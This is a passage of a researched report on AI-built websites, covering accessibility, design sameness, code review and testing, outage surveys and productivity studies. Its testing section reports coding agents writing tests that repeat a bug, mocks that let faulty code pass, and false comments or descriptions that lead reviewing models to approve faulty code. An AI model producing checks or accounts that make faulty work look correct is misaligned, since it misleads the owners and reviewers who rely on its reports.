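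| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional score | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Tokens used | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

Both Skills significantly improved accessibility, but every site still had faults. Five sites got worse with the general Skill. In several runs the agent added longer ARIA labels that no longer matched the visible text, which may help screen-reader users but causes trouble for people who use voice control.

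The general Skill also broke features. The meal planner's functional score fell from 93.06 to 62.50, and the other two projects lost more than 12 points each, probably because agents restructured working pages late in the build. The contrast Skill prompted just as much late activity, but colour changes rarely break features. With only eight sites per project, one or two badly broken sites could account for much of each fall. The result is still a good reason to rerun the functional tests after any accessibility repair.

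Accessibility scores also vary a lot by chance. When the researchers ran the same combination of agent, model and settings three times, the best and worst scores differed by 6.60 points on average. That is more than the average gain from either Skill, so a single rebuilt site could easily score worse.

Asking for accessibility in the prompt doesn't guarantee it either. AudioEye asked tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Lovable to build a WCAG-compliant news site, online store and financial services site. According to KESQ's *Study: AI coding tools do not write accessible code* (2026), the tools fell short of basic standards. AudioEye sells accessibility products, so it had an interest in that result, but the result agrees with the independent study.

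### How human-written sites compare

Huq and colleagues had no human-built versions of their sites to compare with. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues made that comparison, using older models, in *Human or LLM?* (2025). They took ten active websites, including those of the Django and PostgreSQL projects, and had GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder summarise each block of the interface code. A separate copy of the same model then rewrote the code from the summary without seeing the original. The prompts did not mention accessibility.

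The models' code was often more accessible than the human code, especially on contrast and text descriptions of images, but it was weaker on ARIA. Prompts that gave examples or asked the model to criticise its own work helped a little. Feeding a checker's results back to the model helped much more.

A difference in tasks may explain why models beat people on contrast in that study but failed on contrast in all 90 of the later sites. Suh and colleagues' models rebuilt pages that people had already designed, and the researchers kept only versions that looked much like the originals. Huq and colleagues' agents had to choose the colours themselves, and one pale grey for secondary text can cause dozens of faults across a site. The 2025 result is better evidence about writing code for an existing design than about designing a site from nothing.

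The largest set of figures for human-made websites comes from WebAIM, an accessibility organisation that scans the home pages of the top million websites every February. WebAIM (2025) found an average of 51 errors per page and at least one WCAG failure on 94.8% of pages. The most common problems were low contrast (79.1% of pages), missing image descriptions (55.5%) and missing form labels (48.2%).

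These averages can't be compared directly with the 80.43 faulty elements in generated sites, because Huq and colleagues used three checkers instead of one and tested whole tasks, not single pages. The pass rates are more informative. If generated sites passed WebAIM's test as often as popular home pages did in 2026, only about four of the 90 would have passed, so the fact that none passed a stricter test is weak evidence that generated sites are worse.

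The human baseline also varies by tool. In 2025, home pages averaged 28.4 errors when built with the website builder Webflow, 50.0 with WordPress, and 69.6 with Shopify. WebAIM warns that a tool does not necessarily cause the errors on its pages, since different kinds of business choose different tools.

### Did AI make the web less accessible in 2026?

The average rose to 56.1 accessibility errors per page in 2026, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026). The share of pages with a failure rose to 95.9%, its first increase since 2020. *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) reports that many accessibility practitioners blame vibe coding. The argument is that a model trained on the web will reproduce its usual faults.

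That may be part of the explanation, but the yearly figures don't establish it. The second-to-last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Scan | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements | Pages with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 | 95.9% |
| February 2025 | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 | 94.8% |
| February 2026 | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 | 95.9% |

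In 2026 the share of failing pages rose back to its 2024 level, which is a smaller setback than the six years of lost progress Gullo describes. The share peaked at 98.1% in 2020 (Ott, 2026), so about two thirds of the improvement since then remains. Errors per page also fell by 10% between 2024 and 2025, when AI coding tools were already spreading.

The average home page also had 14% more elements in 2026 than in 2025. If the error rate per element had stayed the same, the average page would have had about 58 errors, slightly more than WebAIM found. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026) reports 22.5% growth in elements in one year, but that figure matches the increase over two years, from 1,173 elements.

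Disabled visitors still meet more barriers on each page, even though the rate per element is lower. WebAIM considers that rate unreliable, because developers can lower it by adding elements that do nothing. But the calculation does show that barriers per page can rise without developers coding each element more carelessly. AI may have contributed to the rise by making it easier to add more to a page, but advertising, tracking and larger software libraries could also have contributed. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which pages used generated code and compare them over time with similar pages that did not.

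### Loading speed

Google's Core Web Vitals are a common measure of how quickly a page becomes usable. A good page shows its largest item within 2.5 seconds, responds to a tap within 200 milliseconds, and shifts little while loading. The main causes of slowness are large images and large amounts of JavaScript, which the browser has to download and run.

Generated sites may carry more JavaScript than they need. AI tools often build pages with React, a JavaScript library for interactive interfaces, but a page that only lists a bakery's opening hours doesn't need it. Human-made sites are often heavy too. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, 59% of home pages used jQuery, an older JavaScript library, and 8% used React.

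The studies of accessibility and design don't show which kind of site is faster. Huq and colleagues did not time their 90 sites, and WebAIM counts the elements on a page but doesn't measure load time. A fair test would be to build the same bakery page by hand, with a website builder and with a coding agent, then load all three over the same slow phone connection. The photographs should be identical, because one oversized picture could affect load time more than all the differences in the code.

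Owners can at least measure speed themselves with Lighthouse, a free tool in the Chrome browser that reports loading times and suggests fixes. They can then paste its report into an agent, but they have to think of doing so. In a study of students who built websites with AI, one student said aloud that images should load immediately but never typed that into the prompt.

### Do generated sites look alike?

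That study, *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026), is mainly about design. Graduate students at the University of Washington each made a promotional site for a different real business, mostly with Lovable. The businesses included restaurants, nail studios, a plant nursery and a school in India. The students' grades depended partly on original design that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

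The researchers ran screenshots of the 73 home pages through DINOv3, an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Similar pictures produce similar lists, so the researchers could score every pair of sites for similarity, with 100 for a perfect match. Pairs scored 22.8 on average, but the typical site's closest match scored 49. The most similar pair, two IT consultancies by different students, scored 86.

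To summarise the whole group, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct designs a set contains. With similarities on a scale from 0 to 1, the version they used is:

Vendi score = (number of sites)² ÷ (sum of all squared similarities)

The sum covers every site paired with every site, including itself. The score would be 1 if all 73 sites were identical and 73 if they had nothing in common. It was 12. The sites fell into six recognisable styles, such as a large banner above a grid of cards, though other reasonable settings gave three to twelve groups.

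It is unclear how much of this sameness comes from AI. The students shared a teacher, an assignment and a type of site, and Boussioux and colleagues had no comparison group of hand-made or template sites. They cite earlier research that found websites growing more alike after 2007, partly because developers shared the same libraries. They plan to compare the 73 sites with older agency designs and template sites. Until they do, the figure of 12 describes only this class and is not evidence that generated sites are more uniform than others.

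Recordings of nine students suggest how the tool's defaults persist. The tool decided whatever a student left unspecified, and students rarely questioned the result's originality, which was the subject of only 15 of their 440 spoken judgements. These counts are provisional because an AI model did the first round of qualitative coding on the recordings. In the survey, students with more distinctive sites were no more satisfied than the others.

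Tools can also make a default design look like a deliberate choice. *Design Theater* (2026) tested five interface generators and found reduced variety in their designs, though the tools' explanations presented those designs as tailored to the request.

In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 written sources, tried six tools, and concluded that the tools encourage similar designs by producing a finished page too quickly. They recommend "productive friction", in which the tool pauses to ask the user questions, but they did not test it. For example, before designing a site for a café in São Paulo, the tool could offer several local styles so that the owner doesn't end up with the minimalist look of coffee shops everywhere.

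*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) tested whether adding a structured specification to the prompt makes generated pages more varied. Its researchers generated ten pages at a time from the same content, with and without the specification, and measured variety with the Vendi score. The specification increased variety in both the screenshots and the pages' underlying structure for every model tested. Greater variety gives the owner more designs to choose from, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them suits the business, and most tools show only one design at a time.

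## Can review and testing catch the defects?

Testing and review catch many of the defects in generated code, but each method misses certain kinds of fault. Studies from 2026 also suggest that as teams generate more code, people review less of it. Professional teams usually rely on five safeguards, roughly in this order:

| Safeguard | Faults it finds well | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
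| The agent's own tests | Crashes, features that stop working | Misread requests, cases the agent did not consider |
| Static analysis | Undefined names, swallowed errors, known insecure patterns | Valid code that does the wrong thing, missing checks |
| Review by another model | Logic errors visible in the changed lines | Faults that depend on other files, the database or live behaviour |
| Human review | Poor design, code that will be hard to maintain | Details in large changes, especially when reviewers are overloaded |
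| Staged release, with the option to revert | Crashes and slowdowns under real use | Quiet faults such as wrong totals or exposed data |

An agent can run its tests and a static checker many times within minutes. Reviewers' time is more limited, and a fault that appears only after release has already reached customers.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

Suppose the bakery delivers free on orders of 50 or more, and the agent writes `<=` where it needs `<`:

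```js
function orderTotal(sum) {
  return sum <= 50 ? sum + 4.95 : sum;
}

// Runs the code but checks nothing
test("calculates a total", () => { orderTotal(50); });

// Records what the code does
test("handles an order of 50", () => { expect(orderTotal(50)).toBe(54.95); });

// Checks the bakery's rule
test("delivers free at 50", () => { expect(orderTotal(50)).toBe(50); });
```

The first two tests pass, although the function overcharges a customer who spends exactly 50. The third test fails, and whoever writes it has to start from the bakery's rule instead of the code.

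*All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) describes both kinds of weak test. It cites controlled experiments in which checks written by language models often took a program's actual behaviour as the expected result, so the tests passed despite bugs. It also cites gaps of up to 51% between the code that mature test suites run and the code whose results they check, so high coverage is weak evidence that tests catch bugs.

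Agents also tend to replace parts of a program with stand-ins, known as mocks, in tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that they do so more often than other developers. If the bakery's tests replace the payment service with a mock that accepts every card, they will pass even if the real service would reject the shop's requests.

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared more than 200,000 files and found about the same split between strong and weak checks in tests written by agents and by people. The agents' tests had broader coverage, but they were more likely to pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code.

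Static analysis has an advantage over these tests because its rules don't come from the agent's reading of the request. It still can't find the overcharge, because `sum <= 50` is valid code.

### Review by another model

A reviewing agent reads a proposed change, explores the rest of the project and writes comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents could replace human reviewers. It used 1,000 review tasks, each based on a real bug from the history of one of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was added to the project, and the other half got through and were fixed later. The researchers did not tell the agents that there was a bug to find.

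Claude Opus 5 did best, identifying 71.9% of the bugs in its five top-ranked comments. Each change cost about $3 and took about ten minutes to review. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. This is more informative than the reported 50% catch rate for humans, which follows from how the benchmark was built. Humans and Opus 5 together would reportedly catch 82.1%.

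The benchmark contains only bugs that someone eventually found, and it doesn't count false alarms. The team did the work at Microsoft, which owns Copilot, the program that ran the models.

Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read code and seldom ran it. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines, and they fell as changes grew larger. Results were much worse on 800 tasks from two private company repositories, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the changed lines.

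That is a serious weakness for prompt-built sites. On the hairdresser's booking site, the fault is a missing rule in the database, so an agent that reads only the page's code may miss it.

False descriptions can also mislead reviewing agents. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both described behaviour that the code didn't have, and every model approved the faulty condition. The coding agent often writes these comments and descriptions itself. If it puts "customers can see only their own orders" above the bakery's insecure order page, a reviewing model might overlook the missing check.

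### One company's order to double output

Human reviewers can cover some of these gaps. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than agents at spotting maintainability problems but worse at finding severe bugs. Reviewers also have limited time, and a study of one company describes what happened when the amount of code grew much faster than the number of reviewers.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month, within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so conditions for reaching the target were close to ideal.

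The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. As in the study of Cursor adoption in open-source projects, which Hao He also led, they used difference-in-differences. The comparison group here was colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

The order itself had little immediate effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew as they used it more. By April 2026, ten months after the order, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

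AI may not explain the whole increase, because output also rose among developers who weren't using the tools. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

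Review did not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of developers doing reviews grew by only half.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as the others. The labelled pull requests also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The company reduced human review for both groups, partly by letting automated tools approve some changes.

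### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The company reverted about the same share of its pull requests as before, or a slightly smaller one. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out some loss of quality.

People revert a faulty change only after they notice the fault. If fewer people read the code, more faults can stay hidden, and the revert rate may not change. The share of pull requests that get merged has a similar weakness, because reviewers approve more easily when they are less strict.

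The revert rate can also fall while the number of failures grows. Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests a month and reverts 20 of them, or 2%. If it later merges 3,000 and reverts 45, its revert rate has fallen to 1.5%, but it has more than twice as many failures to undo. At the company in the study, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

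Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests in general. Some may have fixed old bugs and others new AI code, but the researchers had no records to distinguish them. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but this check was coarse because the data didn't show which files each fix changed.

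### Fewer comments on every kind of code

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for the same trend in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026.

People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that carried no trace of AI, the same as in 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap, so it probably comes from a minority of people who submit very many changes. The most extreme were 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes, down from about half in 2024.

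By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-written code as they had written on code in early 2024. For other code the figure was 46%, though some of that code was probably AI-written too.

Fewer review comments don't necessarily mean careless reading, because an automated reviewer may already have dealt with the small problems, and generated changes may contain more lines that need no comment. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company, and 71% of those asked said their reviews now concentrated more on design and intent. But the developers who used AI for reviewing didn't find it any easier to keep up. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether developers understand their own projects, and a decline in review supports their case.

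### Releasing in stages

Some faults appear only when software is in use. An executive at CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, told Fortune (2026) about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down CodeRabbit's database. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, points out that test copies of a system lack real traffic, unusual data and full interaction between services.

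In a staged release, a team sends a new version to a small share of visitors, watches for errors, and either extends the release or reverts it. This works well for catching crashes on a busy site, but small sites have too little traffic for it. If the bakery takes 20 orders a day and sends a tenth of its customers to the new version, that version will get about two orders a day. A fault that affects one order in 50 will take 25 days to appear, on average.

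Reverting restores the old code but doesn't recover leaked customer details or refund an overcharge. If the new version changed the database, the old code may not work with it.

### What the outage surveys measured

A survey in October 2026 appeared to show that AI code had caused outages at four in five organisations. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran it for Undo. Undo sells "Time Travel Debugging" software (introduction to Williamson's *Undo CTO*), so it benefits if companies worry about bugs.

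*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software. Of these, 81% reported at least one "production incident or service outage linked to" their organisation's AI coding tools over the previous six months. That wording covers minor incidents as well as outages, and "linked to" is weaker than "caused by", but the article's summary refers to outages "as a result of AI code".

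A single incident in six months was enough to count, and large companies have incidents whoever writes their code. Suppose a company has eight in that time, and AI wrote the code behind 20% of its changes. If AI code is exactly as reliable as the rest, and the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one involves AI code is:

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

So a figure of about 80% could arise whether AI code is no worse than human code or much worse.

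Other surveys have produced similar numbers. New Relic, which sells monitoring, got 82% (IT Brief UK), and CloudBees, which sells software-delivery tools, got 81% (Digital IT News, *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees*). Qodo, which sells AI code review, makes a stronger claim in *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*. A quarter of its respondents reported a complete outage directly caused by AI code. The agreement between these surveys adds little, because they asked similar questions and every sponsor sells a remedy. Measuring the effect of AI would require comparing incidents per release for AI-written and other changes.

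### What measurably helps

The clearest gains come from feeding test results back to the agent. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) tested this on complete web applications built from written requirements. One model's accuracy was 67.8% without the tests. It rose by 16.8 percentage points when the agent worked through the tests in increments, and by 15.5 points when it tested the project as a whole. Another model, Qwen3.5, didn't improve consistently because it often misread the test failures. It then changed code that already worked and used up its attempts before reaching the real faults.

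Writing tests first also helps. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes tests before the code and then revises both. The system consistently beat the alternatives in the experiments. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) explains that a model that writes faulty code first then bases its tests partly on that code. Still, many of TDD-Agent's remaining failures were programs whose faults its own tests did not expose.

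An independent author might write the missing tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a second agent helps only if it doesn't see the first agent's code, explanation or tests, since any of these could pass on the first agent's misunderstanding. Two copies of one model may still share blind spots because they learned from the same data. The argument is good, but the benefit has not yet been measured.

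Some evidence from code review suggests that combining different models finds no more bugs than running one model repeatedly. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs. Pooling three of its reviews raised that to 60.8%, and pooling reviews from three different models gave 59.8%, each at more than three times the cost. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of problems raised its score to about 62.7%, for roughly the price of a single review. The same request barely helped Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews.

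The evidence for written specifications is weaker, because it comes mostly from asking developers what they find useful. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that reviewers were more willing to spend time on AI-written changes if these had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence beyond automated tests and a named person responsible afterwards. Newman and colleagues found that developers valued documented project knowledge and a round of checking before they submitted code. A specification also gives an independent tester something to test against. For example, a tester needs the bakery's written delivery rule to write the third test above.

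### What an owner who can't read code can check

An owner can use several of these methods without reading any code:

- Write each rule as a sentence with numbers in it before asking for the feature, then try values on both sides of the limit. For the bakery's delivery rule, that means orders of 49.99, 50 and 50.01.
- Give the written rules, and nothing else, to a fresh chat and ask it for a list of tests. Then have the coding agent run them and explain each failure in plain language.
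- Ask for one small change at a time, and afterwards work through a list of everything the site is supposed to do, including the old features. Repeat the important steps while logged out and as a second customer.
- Compare the shop's orders with the payment provider's records every week. A wrong total may produce no error message, but the two lists won't match if the shop records one amount and charges another.
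- Save a copy of the code and a separate copy of the database before each change, and practise restoring both at least once.

The weekly comparison won't catch an overcharge that appears in both lists, so the owner also has to work out a few totals by hand. None of these checks will reliably show whether strangers can read the database, so the access rules need a separate check with the database provider's tools before the site stores any customer details.

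## How much more software gets shipped with AI?

Developers who adopt AI tools write several times as much code, but in the largest study so far they published only about 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program made available to users. The increase in releases is probably smaller because people still have to check, combine and publish what the tools write. People who argue against hand-coding on economic grounds often assume that cheaper code means proportionally more finished software.

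### METR's trials

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each small enough to finish in an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster.

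The trial is now mainly of historical interest. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The developer had kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. Large new projects were also left out, although AI might have helped more with those.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its experiment with newer tools, as described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

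METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long a task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, estimated a 6% speedup overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The slowdown of early 2025 has probably gone, but the trials can't show how large the gain is now.

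Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Even those may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

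Speed and value can rise by different amounts because people change what they do once a tool makes some of their tasks faster. METR (2026) explains this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 50%. The gain in value is somewhere between the two, depending on how much the extra pull requests are worth. If they're worth little, counting pull requests exaggerates what AI has added.

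### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured output at each stage, from lines of code to releases. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's private records of who used Copilot. Because many developers use AI without leaving a trace, they matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They then compared how each developer's output changed from their own average before the adoption date.

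The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the gains from the three generations of tool.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Unattended agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
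| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% with all three kinds of tool. Developers often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could inflate all these numbers. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Busy periods could therefore explain only a small part of the gain in commits.

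The release figure is less reliable than the commit figure. It includes no gain from unattended agents, which could not publish releases themselves. It also covers only developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted the tool, so it misses anyone who needed AI to make their first program. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of Copilot's interactive agent and Codex showed almost no change. That difference may exist because Claude Code's early users were more skilled. The release count also doesn't measure whether each release contained more than before.

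Companies show a similar pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that firms marked as resolved, which happens once the code is in use. The count rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks didn't get longer either, judging by the researchers' model, which predicted how much time an engineer would need for each.

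Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The company that ordered its developers to double their output had the same problem and responded by having people review a smaller share of the changes.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain their results with a weak-link model, in which output depends heavily on the scarcest input. The key number, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for every frame. Above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between generated code and the human work that turns it into a product, so even a lot more code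 can make up for only a little missing human work.

A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect. X is the amount of generated code, H is the amount of human work and Y is the finished output:

Y = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Before AI, X, H and Y all equal 1.

| Generated code (X) | Human work (H) | Finished output (Y) |
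|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 8.4 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 8.4 | 2 | 2.51 |

Setting X to 8.4, which matches the increase in lines of code among users of interactive agents, raises output by only 26%. A thousand times as much code gives the same increase, because X⁻³ shrinks towards zero as X grows, leaving only the part of the formula that depends on human work, H. Doubling H doubles the ceiling on output.

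This is an illustration, because the actual model has several stages. Code goes into files, files into commits, and so on up to releases, and each step needs more human work. The researchers fitted the model to autocomplete alone, since autocomplete helps only with writing the code. The best fit gave a weight of 0.75 to what arrives from the previous stage and 0.25 to the human work at the current one. Applying that formula to the 228% rise in lines of code gives these predictions:

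| Stage | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The model fits the five measurements closely, but the researchers chose its two values to match those same measurements, and they call the model highly stylised. With those values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if the human work stayed the same.

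The model holds human work fixed, but a developer who saves time on code can spend it on the other stages. If writing code used to take half the working day and now takes almost none, H can double, as in the last row of the one-stage table. Developers on GitHub may have moved some of their time this way, but the rise in releases suggests the effect has been limited so far.

### More apps, but not more use

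A release may still have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces and measured their use in the first three months. They measured use by downloads where possible, and by the number of user ratings for Apple's store.

| Marketplace | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 | Total early use of new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | Roughly flat |
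| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | Roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | Falling, as it was before |

On SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, the number of new applications hardly changed. Google Play's increase is also less impressive than it looks, because the store was adding more than 120,000 apps a month in mid-2020.

A growing share of new apps finds almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. On Chrome's, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The extra apps may be worse, people may have limited attention for new software, or some apps may need more than three months to find their users. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations.

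The most extreme example is the Craft suite, in which developers used coding agents to rebuild existing kinds of software. Malo and colleagues report that it produced 12 application repositories in 12 days of public development, a much faster rate than in the other studies. They describe the applications as early versions whose completeness and reliability remain unverified, so they still need testing and correction.

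Flat use of new apps matters less to a small business than to an app developer. The bakery needs one website, and its existing customers will probably find it. The bakery is more likely to be held back by the owner's limited time for writing down the rules, choosing photographs and checking orders.

### Could newer agents remove the limit?

Advocates can argue that the limit is temporary because newer agents also review, test and release software. That argument has some weight because the evidence from these studies predates Claude Fable 5. Demirer and colleagues studied people who had adopted the tools by December 2025, using activity data to March 2026 and marketplace data to May. Chen and Stratton's data also end in March, and METR published its follow-up in February.

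Demirer and colleagues' own results also support this. If interactive agents only supplied more code, releases could have risen by at most about 9% under the fitted model, but the measured gain was 20%. Agents must therefore have also helped with later stages or freed time for them. Unattended agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, which fits with them opening pull requests themselves. Among early Claude Code users, the gain in commits jumped after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

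The newest models speed up well-defined work even more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as the Opus 4.6 group made in eight. The task had a single, easily measured goal, so the result is better evidence about writing code than about deciding whether a product is ready.

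Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the weak link limits output less than an elasticity of 0.25 suggests, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa reasons that people who can choose how to spend their time would not keep producing so much code if it were nearly useless without more human work. With an elasticity of 0.3, the contributors would have to write code about 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5 and that the contributors' total output has probably risen about 2.5 times.

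This argument's weakness is that it infers output from lines of code. Kwa acknowledges that AI code may be wordier. If it takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the estimated gain falls to about twofold. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, or written because producing it is fun. The GitHub developers with interactive agents increased their lines of code about eightfold, roughly as much as Anthropic's staff did, but published only 20% more releases. Anthropic's staff have stronger models and do different work, so both results could be right.

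There is also direct evidence that the newest models still need people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The tasks weren't software releases, but they involved the kind of judgement that the later stages of software work also require. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and to move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software, which assumes people will still be needed for that work for a while.

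The limit will probably loosen, and the 30% figure is likely too low for the tools of late 2026. How much too low depends on the later stages, and nobody has yet repeated the release counts with the newer models. A generated site counts as a release even if its owner publishes it without checking it. If the count rose, researchers would therefore have to measure faults as well as releases to know whether agents had taken over the checking or people had stopped doing it.

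## When does a generated website cost less than a hand-coded one?

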